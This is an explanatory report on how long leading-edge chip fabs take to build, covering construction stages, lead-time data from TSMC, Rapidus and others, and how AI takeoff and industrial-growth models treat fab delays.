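# How far superhuman AI and robots could shorten the time needed to build leading-edge chip fabs

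## What a fab's lead time consists of

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. Leading-edge fabs use the newest generations of manufacturing technology, which the processors that train and run AI depend on. A fab's lead time is the time from the decision to build it to volume output, which is currently years. Some forecasters of rapid AI progress expect superhuman AI and capable robots to cut this to months, but many people who build and run fabs think that is impossible.

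The disagreement matters because AI and robots that can build fabs could create a feedback loop, in which chips from those fabs run more AI, which can then build more fabs. The speed of this loop depends partly on how long each fab takes to build.

### How a fab makes chips

A fab makes chips on wafers, discs of very pure silicon cut from a single crystal. Modern fabs use wafers 30 centimetres across and make dozens or hundreds of copies of a chip on each one at once. They build the chips up in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring above. Every layer goes through much the same cycle. One machine lays down a thin film and another coats it with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist, a developer washes part of the resist away, and a plasma etches the film where it is bare. Other machines then clean, often polish, and measure the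 wafer before it goes back for the next layer. A leading-edge chip has several dozen patterned layers, each needing a dozen or more operations, so the total passes a thousand steps.

That many steps take a lot of machines. If a fab starts 25,000 wafers a month and each needs 1,000 steps, it must carry out 25 million wafer-steps a month, or about 35,000 an hour if it never stops. At 100 wafers an hour per machine, this takes about 350 machines, and many real machines are slower. Exyte, an engineering company that has worked on close to 300 fabs, describes a large modern one with 2,000 production tools (the industry's word for machines). Each tool needs about 50 connections to utilities and process supplies, according to a Semiconductor Digest report on a talk by Exyte executive Herbert Blaschitz.

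The tools stand in a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air, because one speck of dust can ruin a chip. The limit is 10 or 100 particles of half a micron or larger per cubic foot of air, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States. The lithography machines for the finest layers use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. One of these machines weighs 71 tonnes, and technicians have to assemble it on site in four stages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus is first Japanese company to install ASML's cutting-edge EUV machine*.

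A node is one generation of manufacturing process. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, calls two of its nodes N3 and N2. It began high-volume production on N2 in late 2025 and plans to begin on a later node, A14, in 2028, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The node affects a fab's lead time because the first fab on a new node has to help develop the recipe that later fabs can copy.

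Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Raising it is slow because the manufacturing steps interact. The Samsung engineer gives the example of a changed setting in step 50 that causes defects in step 350. Fabs constantly adjust each tool's settings to keep all the steps working together, and they spend more than $20 billion a year on the measuring equipment and software for this, according to SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos*.

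### From bare site to full output

A project starts with a site, a design and permits. According to Exyte's figures from early 2025, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, permits and design take 6 to 13 months in Taiwan and 14 to 20 in the United States. Construction starts before the design is finished, after 6 months in Taiwan and 14 in the United States. It then takes 13 months in Taiwan and 24 in the United States, for totals of 19 and 38 months.

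In a panel discussion that Entegris' *End-to-End Manufacturing Excellence* summarizes, Blaschitz attributes the gap between regions to permits and regulation rather than to the physical build. His company's numbers only partly fit this explanation. Of the 19-month gap between Taiwan and the United States, 8 months come from a later start to construction and 11 from slower construction. Taiwanese crews work around the clock and have built so many fabs that they need far less detail in their drawings.

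Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs* explains that builders work from the bottom up and from the outside in. They lay the foundations, put up the concrete and steel frame, build the interiors, and finally install the pipes, ducts and cables that serve the tools. All this takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. The American memory-chip maker Micron (2026) broke ground for a fab in New York in January 2026 and poured the first concrete about six months later, in July, which was more than a quarter ahead of its plan. At its first fab in Idaho, the structural frame was standing in late 2025, as footage on Micron's *U.S. expansion* page shows, and the company expects the first wafers about a year and a half later, in mid-2027.

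Much of that time goes into the cleanroom, the utilities and the tools. Crews bring temperature, pressure and humidity under control before they move in the production tools. Most tools take hours or days to install and tune, but lithography machines take far longer, according to 3DTested's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US*. Owners order the tools much earlier. The research group Epoch AI puts delivery of the main equipment at 12 to 18 months, and the Entegris panel heard that owners in Asia reserve scarce tools 18 to 24 months ahead.

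The best-documented recent case is Rapidus, a Japanese newcomer that has built a fab for 2-nanometre chips on the island of Hokkaido and is now testing its process. It broke ground in September 2023 and finished the cleanroom in 2024, according to ServeTheHome's *Rapidus Starts 2nm Gate All Around Prototype Production at IIM-1*. AEI reported that the fab's first EUV machine arrived in December 2024 and exposed its first wafer on 1 April 2025. By June, the company had connected more than 200 tools.

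Installation overlaps with qualification, in which engineers check that each tool meets its specification and then that the tools in sequence produce working transistors. In a news report reposted by SemiWiki, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, puts the time from moving the equipment in to production at about a year. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025) reports a similar figure, up to a year, but measured from when the tools are already installed.

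Qualification requires real wafers, and the Samsung engineer notes that a single wafer can take months to pass through all the steps. Rapidus had a prototype transistor with the expected electrical behaviour in July 2025, three months after the first exposure (Tom's Hardware, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*). Customers also want to test chips from a new fab before they buy in volume. At Micron's Idaho fab, this testing comes after the first wafer output (Tom's Hardware, *Micron details new U.S. fab projects*).

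The last stage is the ramp, when the fab raises its output and yield to the planned level. SemiWiki quotes Wei as saying that this takes one to two years, on top of two to three years for building. Futurum's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* gives a narrower measure, the time a chip takes to reach commercial yield after its designers hand over the finished design. That now takes about a year at advanced nodes, compared with three to six months at older ones.

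| Stage | Present duration | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Site, design and permits | 6–13 months in Taiwan, 14–20 in the US | Tom's Hardware |
| Foundations and shell | About 6 months from groundbreaking to first concrete in New York; all construction together 13 months in Taiwan, 24 in the US | Micron; Tom's Hardware |
| Cleanroom and utilities | Within the construction total above; at Rapidus, 15 months at most from groundbreaking to finished cleanroom | ServeTheHome |
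| Tool delivery | 12–18 months from order; scarce tools reserved 18–24 months ahead | Epoch AI; Entegris |
| Tool installation | Hours to days for most tools; about 3 months from delivery to first exposure for an EUV machine | 3DTested; AEI |
| Qualification | About a year from move-in to production, installation included | SemiWiki |
| First wafers | Months per wafer; about 3 months from first exposure to working prototype at Rapidus | *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*; Tom's Hardware |
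| Ramp | 1–2 years | SemiWiki |

Adding up the rows would overstate the total, because the stages overlap. Companies order tools before the walls are up, and Rapidus began installing its EUV machine while the fab was still under construction.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Published lead times range from about a year and a half to five years, in good part because they are measurements of different things.

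Rapidus shows how far apart the answers can lie for one building. From groundbreaking to the first EUV exposure took 19 months, and to a working prototype transistor 22. The company aims for mass production in 2027, which would be 40 to 51 months after groundbreaking. All of these are fair answers to the question of how long the fab took, or will take. (Rapidus is also developing a process that it has never run before, so its last stretch is longer than that of a company copying its own node.)

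Measured lead time depends just as much on which event counts as the start. TSMC announced in October 2026 that it would build another N3 fab in Tainan, with production starting in the first half of 2028, only 14 to 20 months later (Evertiq, *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan*, 2026). But a company may have decided to build and secured land, designs and tools long before it tells investors.

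TSMC's first fab in Arizona is at the other extreme. The company announced in 2020 that it would build in the United States, and the fab reached volume production in late 2024, according to City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that it was still ramping in July 2026. TSMC needed at least four years from announcement to volume production in Arizona, and plans on less than two in Tainan. Some of that difference is real, since TSMC has built in Tainan many times and was new to Arizona, but we can't tell how much from the dates alone.

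A fab can't start making chips as soon as its building is finished. TSMC told investors in April 2026 that construction of its second Arizona fab was complete. It was installing tools by October, and production should start in the third quarter of 2027, at least 14 months after the building was finished.

Sources often leave the end point of a lead time unclear, and sometimes they change it. According to Semiconductor Digest, Exyte's 38 months for an American fab run from permitting and design until wafer production can start. Entegris gives nearly the same figure, from the same Exyte executive, in answer to how long a site takes to be ready for equipment, but then refers to a running fab. By Wei's rule, those two end points are about a year apart. Wei himself spoke of one to two years "to ramp it up", which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC expanding 3nm capacity in Taiwan, U.S., Japan* (2026) reported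 as one to two years to begin mass production.

Three clocks cover most of what people quote:

- **Groundbreaking to first wafer:** two to three years, in a Deloitte estimate that Semiconductor Engineering cites. This leaves out permits and the ramp.
- **Groundbreaking to volume output:** roughly a year more where qualification goes well, and two or more in a case like Rapidus.
- **Decision to full capacity:** the longest, since it takes in permits at one end and the whole ramp at the other. Epoch AI, which reckons that lead times grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in computing power, puts a new leading-edge fab at four to five years. It admits in a note that both ends of its count are vague and that it stops somewhere between the first chips and full capacity.

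For the feedback loop the last two matter most, because a first wafer runs no AI.

### Three cases of automation

"Superhuman AI" can mean different things for a building site. In *cognitive automation*, AI does all the office and engineering work, and humans still do the physical work. In *full automation*, robots also do all the physical work, including the work at ASML and its suppliers, but they use present-day tools and processes. In *full automation with new technology*, superhuman AI also invents new tools, materials and processes.

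Concrete, for example, often needs around a month to reach full strength, according to the Samsung engineer. Under cognitive automation, AI can schedule other work around the wait. Under full automation, robots can pour every foundation on the site at once, but each slab still has to harden. This wait is a minimum duration, meaning the shortest time a step needs with a given technology, however many workers or machines are available. Only new technology, such as a mix that hardens in hours, would change it, and the engineer names such a mix as evidence that would change his or her mind.

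An estimate is therefore of little use unless it states which case it assumes. The Samsung engineer imagines AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, and concludes that leading-edge chip capacity would grow by 17 to 18% a year over the next two to three years instead of 14%, which would cut its doubling time from a little over five years to a little over four. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included.

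The two seem to contradict each other, but they partly address different scenarios. The engineer considers humanoid robots and says they would add little, but assumes they would work mostly as technicians in and around fabs while ASML's output stays limited. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes robots work in every industry, including those that make the machines. He also assumes no new technology, though he expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings. His figure is an average over a whole economy, so it can't show how long a chip fab would take to build. Both figures describe growth in output, which can speed up without any fab being built faster if companies start more of them at once.

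Within any one case, the gain still depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Suppose robots could put up a fab building in six months. If the owner ordered the lithography machines on the first day and they took the present 12 to 18 months to arrive, the building would stand empty for another 6 to 12 months. For every stage in the table, we therefore need to ask how much shorter it could become in each of the three cases and whether the fab would then open any sooner.

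## What growth and takeoff models assume about building fabs

Several researchers have modelled how fast AI and the economy could grow once machines can do most human work. Growth in all of these models depends on chips, but they treat the time it takes to build a fab very differently. In such models, building fabs faster matters a great deal in the first few years, but it matters less for long-run growth than most people would guess.

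### Delays as waits and delays as costs

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to automate all of it. Davidson measures progress in effective compute, the amount of computation in the largest AI training run multiplied by the efficiency of the software. His best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. Developers can close that gap with better software, chips that do more computation per dollar, and more spending on chips.

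In his model, a new chip design reaches the market after a delay, which he sets at one year. This is an average over hardware improvements that need new fabs and improvements that don't, so it isn't an estimate of how fast someone could build a fab. His aggressive setting is no delay, for new designs that existing production lines can make immediately. His conservative setting is two and a half years, his figure for building a new fab. When a reader asked whether the delay could be much longer if the companies that make fab tools also needed new factories, he agreed that it could.

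The number of chips depends on a separate assumption. At some point investors "wake up" to what AI is worth, and from then on world spending on AI computing doubles about every three years, or faster if the whole economy speeds up. Davidson bases this guess partly on how long it takes to build a fab, recent semiconductor revenue, and how quickly countries expanded munitions production in wartime.

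Neither assumption affects Davidson's results much. In the median simulation, AI goes from 20% to full automation in about three years. Spending that doubles every three years contributes only a factor of two in that time, out of a gap of several thousand. Better software, better chips and a bigger share of existing chips for the largest training run must supply the rest. When Davidson ranked his assumptions by their effect on takeoff speed, the hardware delay was not among the seven he listed. His scenario is close to what the previous section called cognitive automation, and it can end before a fab ordered at its start opens. He expects AI to speed up fab construction years before it can do all cognitive work, but he gives no engineering argument for this in his summary.

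Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole world economy. An imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips and research to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. The model includes no delay for building fabs. The planner can use new chips as soon as it has paid for them, but their price rises steeply with the speed of expansion. Epoch AI explains in its documentation that this rising price represents the difficulty of making many chips quickly.

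Suppose the planner wants to add a fraction x to the world's computing power in a year. Measured against the value of the existing stock, it has to spend

((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χa)

where χ sets how steeply costs rise and a is a timescale in years. The default values are χ = 4 and a = 2. The two years come from data on 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. This leaves out permits and most of the ramp. The exponent has weaker support. Economists often use 2 for ordinary capital, and *GATE* has a higher value on the general grounds that the chip supply chain is unusually hard to expand.

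With these defaults, adding 10% in a year costs about a third more per chip than a very slow expansion would. Adding 50% costs nearly four times as much per chip, and adding 100% costs ten times as much. (Readers who check the paper will find a worked example in which 70% of the investment is lost, for a milder setting with χ = 2 and a = 1. The formula gives a loss of 27% there, so the paper seems to have swapped the share lost with the share that survives. With the default settings for chips, the same rate of spending loses 63%.)

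*GATE* represents delays as a price, so a planner with enough money can triple the world's computing power within a year. In reality, no amount of money will get chips this year from a fab that breaks ground today. Epoch AI, which built the model, notes in a later analysis that models like GATE don't represent serial delays very explicitly, and calls GATE's conclusion that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI right away dubious. The model's documentation also warns that its numbers are much less reliable than its qualitative patterns, and that they are conditional forecasts rather than Epoch AI's own predictions. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI acknowledges that GATE leaves out some bottlenecks, but worries that people who add them to make its results less extreme are forcing the model to give the answer they want.

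The later analysis is the one that adds about a year of lead time for each tenfold increase in computing power. Epoch AI gets this figure by asking what a company has to wait for at each level of spending:

| What the company needs | Approximate investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A major upgrade of an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
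| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A later passage in the same article implies eight months per tenfold increase, but this table goes from half a year at around $200 million to four and a half years at $300 billion. That is slightly more than a year per tenfold increase.

From this, Epoch AI concludes that the first trillion-dollar computing cluster will arrive around 2035. On the growth trend of 2025, when OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing power, it would have arrived around 2030. If the longer lead times only delayed the end of the project, they would add about two years, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little under two tenfold steps. The other three years seem to come from the assumption that investors pay for one step, wait to see what it earns, and only then pay for the next. That is a reasonable description of cautious companies,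 but an investor who was sure of the returns could start several steps at once and avoid those three years, even if no fab opened any sooner.

### How fast robots and factories could multiply

Under full automation, the limit on growth is how quickly machines can make more machines. Forecasters usually express this speed as a doubling time, which is how long the number of robots or the output of the economy takes to double.

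Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) is a rough research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI. It estimates that robots could double in number in about a year, using today's physical technology but with cheap AI to control it. For comparison, the world's robot population took six years to double most recently. The estimate rests on two calculations:

- **Capital in manufacturing:** Divide the value of the factories and machines by the value they add each year. In 2022 American manufacturing had about $5.4 trillion of physical capital and added about $2.6 trillion of value, which gives 2.1 years.
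- **A single robot:** Divide the cost of a humanoid robot by the value of its work each year. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and be twice as productive as the average worker, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it pays for itself in five months.

(The published note prints both ratios upside down and gives the manufacturing figures in billions. Its conclusions only make sense with the versions above.)

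Strictly speaking, both ratios are payback times. If the owners reinvest everything continuously, new machines start making machines before the old ones have paid for themselves, so the doubling time is about 0.7 times the payback time. That would be 1.4 years for manufacturing and three and a half months for the robot.

Forethought then adjusts both numbers to about a year. The manufacturing figure could fall below two years because factories could run day and night and AI might get two to four times as much output from the same equipment. The five-month figure for robots is too optimistic because a robot's price today covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Companies typically spread that cost over about ten years. If the number of factories has to double every year, the robots a factory makes must cover its cost in one year, which makes the annual charge ten times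 higher. Robots would also have to build factories in weeks to keep up with a five-month doubling time, which Forethought accepts would be very expensive and probably require new technology.

These estimates are accurate to within a factor of a few at best. The main text gives about one year for the first doublings, but the appendix with the calculations ends by giving "a few years".

Binder's 2026 estimate, which the previous section introduced, is much more careful. He starts with government tables showing what each of 398 American industries buys from the others. He adds how much equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out, then replaces the workers with computers and with robots at $30,000 each. Finally he looks for the mix of industries that would grow fastest if the economy reinvested all its output. Economists call this maximum the von Neumann growth rate. It is the largest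 g for which

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

has a solution, where x lists the output of every industry and none of the outputs is negative. Ax is what the industries use up as inputs, Dx is what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment they need in order to grow at the rate g. An economy with a single industry shows how this works. If $100 of machines makes $100 of new machines a year, and $20 of that goes on inputs and repairs, the other $80 can go into expansion, and the stock grows at a rate of 0.8 a year.

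Binder gets a growth rate of 0.56 a year if factories keep their present hours, and 0.79 if they run almost around the clock. These are continuous rates, so 0.79 means the economy doubles in ten to eleven months. The cost of the robots hardly matters, since each pays for itself in about six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the economy still doubles in just over two years at present hours. The speed at which heavy industry can make more of its own equipment limits growth, and the fastest-growing economy contains far more machinery, metal production and construction than today's.

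Binder treats a construction lag as extra capital. If the economy doubles every ten or eleven months, money that sits in a half-built factory for two years misses more than two doublings. He therefore raises the capital that each industry needs, recalculates the growth rate, and repeats this until the two are consistent. However, the lags he assumes are short. He takes six months as the best current practice for a large factory, based on Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which took 168 days, and he thinks robot crews could cut this to between three and six months. Since builders spend the money gradually, he halves these times to get an average wait of two to three months.

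A fab is much harder to finish than a car plant. Even TSMC's planned N3 fab in Tainan, the fastest case in the previous section, needs 14 to 20 months from announcement to production. Binder's lags may be realistic for an average factory, but nobody has built a leading-edge fab nearly that fast.

The maximum growth rate also assumes that the economy already has the right mix of industries. In a follow-up, Binder calculates how long the present American economy would take to reach that mix if consumption stayed at today's level and everything else went into growth. Machinery and metals double within months, because the United States makes so little of them compared with what rapid growth would need. Energy takes the longest of the key industries, so he uses it as a yardstick for the whole economy. With factories running around the clock, energy output doubles in 2.4 years if new capital works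 immediately. It takes about four years if construction takes half a year and equipment a tenth of a year, which he considers plausible. The next doubling takes about two more years.

If every industry had to wait a full year for new capital, that wait would add more than three years to the first doubling of energy output, which would then take 5.6 years. This is probably because the expansion has to pass through several layers, with machine builders growing before they can equip the factories that supply power plants. Chip production has similar layers, since toolmakers have to expand before they can equip many more fabs.

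### How much a delay slows growth

A toy formula helps to separate the delay from the growth rate. It is only an illustration, and no substitute for the models above. Suppose that a unit of capital produces r units of new capital a year, and that new capital starts working L years after someone pays for it. If everything grows steadily at a rate g, the fabs and factories that open today were a purchase of L years ago, when the economy was smaller by a factor of e^(gL). This gives

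g·e^(gL) = r

With Binder's 0.79 for r, the results are:

| Wait between payment and use | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years |
| 4 years | 0.27 | 2.6 years |

Cutting the lead time by a factor of eight, from four years to six months, makes growth only about 2.2 times faster. Even with a long lead time, the economy can grow quickly by having many projects under way at once, so a four-year lead time does not mean that output needs four years to double.

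The wait in the formula starts at payment, and owners spread their payments over the project. If spending is even over a four-year project, the average wait is two years. The two-year row therefore fits a fab with today's lead time better than the four-year row does, and the possible gain from faster building is even smaller.

The same formula shows why *GATE* may work better than it looks. When growth is steady, a two-year wait also acts like a price, because the owner has to pay today for the much larger amount of capacity that will open in two years. Relative to the capacity opening now, this multiplies the bill by e^(2g). The table compares that with the cost per chip in the model, ignoring the replacement of old chips:

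| Growth rate per year | Cost multiple in *GATE* | Cost multiple from a two-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 39 | 55 |

The numbers are surprisingly close, given that Epoch AI chose the exponent by judgement. The steep price seems to be a decent approximation once growth is steady. It goes wrong when growth suddenly speeds up, because the model's planner can then pay to skip a wait that real companies can't.

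A fixed delay matters more if technology keeps improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. Training a new AI model takes about three months, and getting new chip technology into fabs and printing enough chips takes many months. Building new fabs takes years, so the chip production loop has the longest lag. Yet Forethought gives that loop an 80% chance of accelerating on its own, compared with 65% for chip technology and 50% for software.

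"Accelerating" here means that each doubling takes less time than the one before. A loop can accelerate and still be slow for years, so the high probability is consistent with the long lag. The argument is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, whereas twice as many researchers may not make twice as many discoveries. If robots also improve the technology at all, doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Scarce raw materials could weaken this effect, but Forethought points out that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The 80% estimate does not account for regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

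In the toy formula, this is an argument that r will rise. That seems right under full automation with new technology, but a rising r speeds up growth much less if the delay stays the same. Forethought estimates that if robots became twice as easy to make, their growth rate would double. With a fixed two-year wait, doubling r speeds up growth by only about 44%. Increasing r tenfold shortens the doubling time from 1.9 years to about eight months. With the same r and no wait, it would be about a month.

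So for chip production to double every few months or faster, which Forethought thinks could eventually happen, fab lead times must fall too. Forethought expects AI to invent faster ways to build fabs, but doesn't estimate how much faster. Its main evidence for the ultimate limit on doubling speed is that fruit flies, and therefore their brains, can double in number within days. This is a fair reply to the claim that physics rules out such speeds, but it is very weak evidence about fabs. Forethought itself notes that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software as a chip can.

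### Whether chips could hold back everything else

A commenter on Binder's essay objected that leading-edge chips might be the main bottleneck. The commenter argued that doubling their production every year with current technology could be difficult, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times. The bottleneck might appear perhaps at the economy's fourth doubling rather than its first. The commenter still thought this was unlikely to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion, and mainly wanted somebody to analyse it.

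Binder replied that he didn't see how chips would be the bottleneck in an economy already organized for fast growth. Chip production is a small part of the capital such an economy needs, even under pessimistic assumptions about cost. The economy can also make up for long lead times by producing more, which for chips means starting more fabs at once.

For long-run growth, the arithmetic supports him. If the economy doubles every year and a fab takes four years to build, the fabs that companies start this year need 16 times the capacity of the ones that open this year. The economy may be able to afford this if fabs are a small enough share of all capital. We can extend the toy formula so that only some capital takes four years to build and the rest works immediately. If all capital works immediately, the economy doubles in ten to eleven months. If 1% of capital takes four years, the doubling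 time is 12 months. If 10% does, it is 17 months, which is still far below the 31 months we get when all capital takes four years.

But starting more fabs doesn't speed up the first one. If robots could do all physical work tomorrow and companies immediately broke ground on 16 times as many fabs, none of those fabs would make a chip until the first had gone through every stage. Until then, chip output depends on existing fabs and those already under construction. The Samsung engineer from the previous section says leading-edge capacity normally grows 14% a year. If that continued for four years, capacity would be about 70% higher, while energy output in Binder's model would have doubled. So chips would fall behind the rest of the economy, though not by a huge amount.

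The bigger problem is that demand for chips would probably jump at the start rather than rise in step with the economy, because every worker that AI replaces needs computing power. Binder estimates that one server with eight AI chips could replace over a hundred workers. *GATE* puts the world's labour force at 3.6 billion people, so replacing all of them would take about 28 million servers, or 220 million chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC made one to two million Nvidia H100s, then the leading AI chip, in 2024. Production has grown since and newer chips are more powerful, but the jump would still be very large.

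At Binder's price of $425,000 per server, including its share of the data centre, 28 million servers cost about $12 trillion, less than 3% of the $450 trillion at which *GATE* values the world's physical capital. A model that counts capital in dollars will therefore show chips as a minor item, even if the world can't make them in time. The number of workers per server is very uncertain, because it depends on how much computation it takes to match a human brain, and the plausible range Binder cites covers a factor of 10,000. If AI needs much less computation than his central estimate, existing fabs might be enough for a long time, but if it needs much more, chips would no longer be a minor item even in dollars.

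An average over a whole country can also hide a shortage of one product within a large industry. Binder's transition model has only 71 sectors, and chips share one with computers and other electronics, so that sector can grow in the model even if one product in it can't. The tables also describe the American economy, which imports most of its leading-edge chips from Taiwan and its EUV machines from the Netherlands, and Binder keeps net exports fixed. His figures are therefore of little use for estimating how fast ASML could make more machines. Forethought's manufacturing average has the same problem, and Forethought acknowledges that one slow-improving kind of capital could hold back all the others.

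Another reader suggested that some of the robots and AI could perhaps run on chips from older nodes, which don't need EUV and so might be much easier to scale up.

Binder admitted that he hadn't studied chips in detail and might be missing a bottleneck inside a larger sector. He thought it would be easy to model chips separately, and he put that on his to-do list. A model that did this would need a realistic lead time for fabs, which depends first on how much of the building work can happen at the same time.

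## How much of construction and tool installation can be done at the same time

Extra workers or robots shorten a project only where their tasks can run side by side. The steps on the critical path have to follow one another, so they set the finishing date. Suppose a fab takes 30 months to build and equip, and 9 of those months go on steps in the chain that nobody can shorten. If robots do everything else ten times faster, the other 21 months shrink to about 2, so the whole job takes about 11. With unlimited robots it still takes 9. In general,

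new duration = fixed part + (old duration − fixed part) ÷ speed-up

Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program can run with more processors. Here, making 70% of the job ten times faster makes the whole job only 2.7 times faster, and no number of robots could make it more than 3.3 times faster.

The 9-month figure is invented. A real one is hard to find because speeding up part of the work changes the critical path. *Speed and Resiliency Still Rule*, an interview published by the design firm SMMA, gives delivery times for major building equipment of six months for some components and more than a year for others. A cooling unit that takes ten months to arrive causes little delay if a crew needs a year to put up the building. If robots put it up in three months, they would have to wait another seven for the unit, unless the owner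 ordered it before groundbreaking. But a fixed wait doesn't delay the project if crews have other useful work to do in the meantime.

The delays in a fab project have several different causes, and more labour helps with only some of them:

| Stage | What the crews wait for | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Design and permits | Approvals, bids and finished drawings | Permits and contracts; missing information |
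| Foundations and frame | Concrete that has to harden and cool; room for cranes and trucks | Chemistry and physics; crowding |
| Cleanroom and utilities | Transformers and cooling units; other trades in the same ceiling space; details of tools that the owner hasn't chosen yet | Undelivered equipment; crowding; missing information |
| Tool installation | The tools; unloading space; the toolmakers' specialists | Undelivered equipment; crowding |
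| Testing and sign-off | Inspectors; pipes that have to become clean enough; machines that have to settle | Permits; physics |

### Why some countries build faster

Exyte's figures, published in Tom's Hardware, give 38 months for a fab in the US and 19 for one in Taiwan. Physics can't explain the gap, because concrete and steel behave the same way everywhere. Singapore and Malaysia are also much faster than the US, at 23 months, 16 of them for construction, while Europe takes 34. Semiconductor Digest reports that Exyte's Blaschitz also showed a very large American-owned fab in Taiwan that took about 20 months, so the speed seems to come from the location and the local crews more than from the owner.

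The American build time is measured until wafer production can start, but Exyte's *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* measures the Taiwanese one until handover, when the builder passes the fab to its owner. If the end points differ, the gap between the two countries is smaller than it looks. But both numbers come from one Exyte comparison, so they more likely share an end point that was described imprecisely.

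Permits explain part of the gap. They take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, which sets a maximum time for some approvals (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025, *TSMC Overseas Fabs*). According to Nikkei Asia's *Inside the US chip revolution unfolding in Arizona*, Thomas Liu, a project manager at United Integrated Services, a Taiwanese contractor building for TSMC in Phoenix, expected an inspection of power lines in one small area to take a day. It took three months, partly because his team didn't know what the officials were looking for. Phoenix had never hosted such a plant, and TSMC and the local officials wrote about 18,000 rules together.

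Builders need to learn most of this only once, so later fabs should be quicker to build. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* summarizes a Nikkei report that the first Arizona fab took nearly five years and that TSMC now expects to need about two, as in Taiwan. The article counts the five years from groundbreaking, but the figure fits only if counted from the 2020 announcement. The Taiwanese press reports a smaller improvement, from about three years to 1.5–2 years, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026). Investors quoted there credit faster work on the cleanroom and the mechanical and electrical systems.

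These are mostly expectations so far. TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab in 2025, and Chen reports that the first tools should enter the building in September 2027, at least 21 months later. Exyte's figure for all construction in Taiwan is 13 months. Labour is one likely reason for the difference. Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC's Wei told President Trump that finishing the whole Arizona expansion in five years would be "very, very difficult" because there are too few skilled workers. In Japan, TSMC blamed traffic congestion for delays to its second fab.

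People in the industry have long thought that fabs could be built much faster. *Accelerated time to market for future 300-mm fabs* (Ward, Horwath and colleagues, 1997) set out a plan to make the first wafers one year after design began and reach full output after two years. At the time, reaching these milestones took about two years and four years. Crews were already working around the clock, so the plan aimed to save time by reducing waiting. Architects would use standard templates, toolmakers would deliver standard machines that plug in, and suppliers and local officials would join the project from the first day. In the paper's own model, opening a processor fab in half the usual time could bring in an extra $20 billion over three years.

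Nearly thirty years later, the industry still needs two to three years from groundbreaking to first wafers. But a leading-edge fab now costs more than $20 billion, compared with $2 billion for the plan's typical fab. Even after inflation, builders do several times as much work as in 1997 in roughly the same time. This suggests that a lot of the work can be done in parallel, but also that the last year is hard to remove, since companies with billions of dollars at stake haven't managed it.

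### How long concrete really takes

A large fab contains about 785,000 cubic yards (600,000 cubic metres) of concrete, according to Exyte. Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction between cement and water, and extra workers can't speed that up.

The familiar figure of a month for concrete comes from engineers specifying the pressure that a test cylinder must withstand 28 days after casting. The date is only a convention. An ordinary mix reaches about 40% of its 28-day strength in three days, 65% in a week and 90% in two weeks, and then keeps gaining strength slowly for months.

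A structure can bear a load as soon as its concrete is strong enough for that load. Builders usually remove the moulds from columns after a day or so, and the props from under a floor once it has about three quarters of its design strength, which they check with test cylinders kept on site or temperature sensors in the slab. At that point the floor has to carry only itself, the crews and their materials, because the tools arrive many months later. Since they don't have to wait for the concrete to reach full strength, crews on tall buildings often cast a new floor every week.

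A fab has a foundation and only a few main levels, so the unavoidable waits for ordinary concrete to harden add up to perhaps a month. Much of that time overlaps with other work, because crews can cast one end of a large building while the other end hardens.

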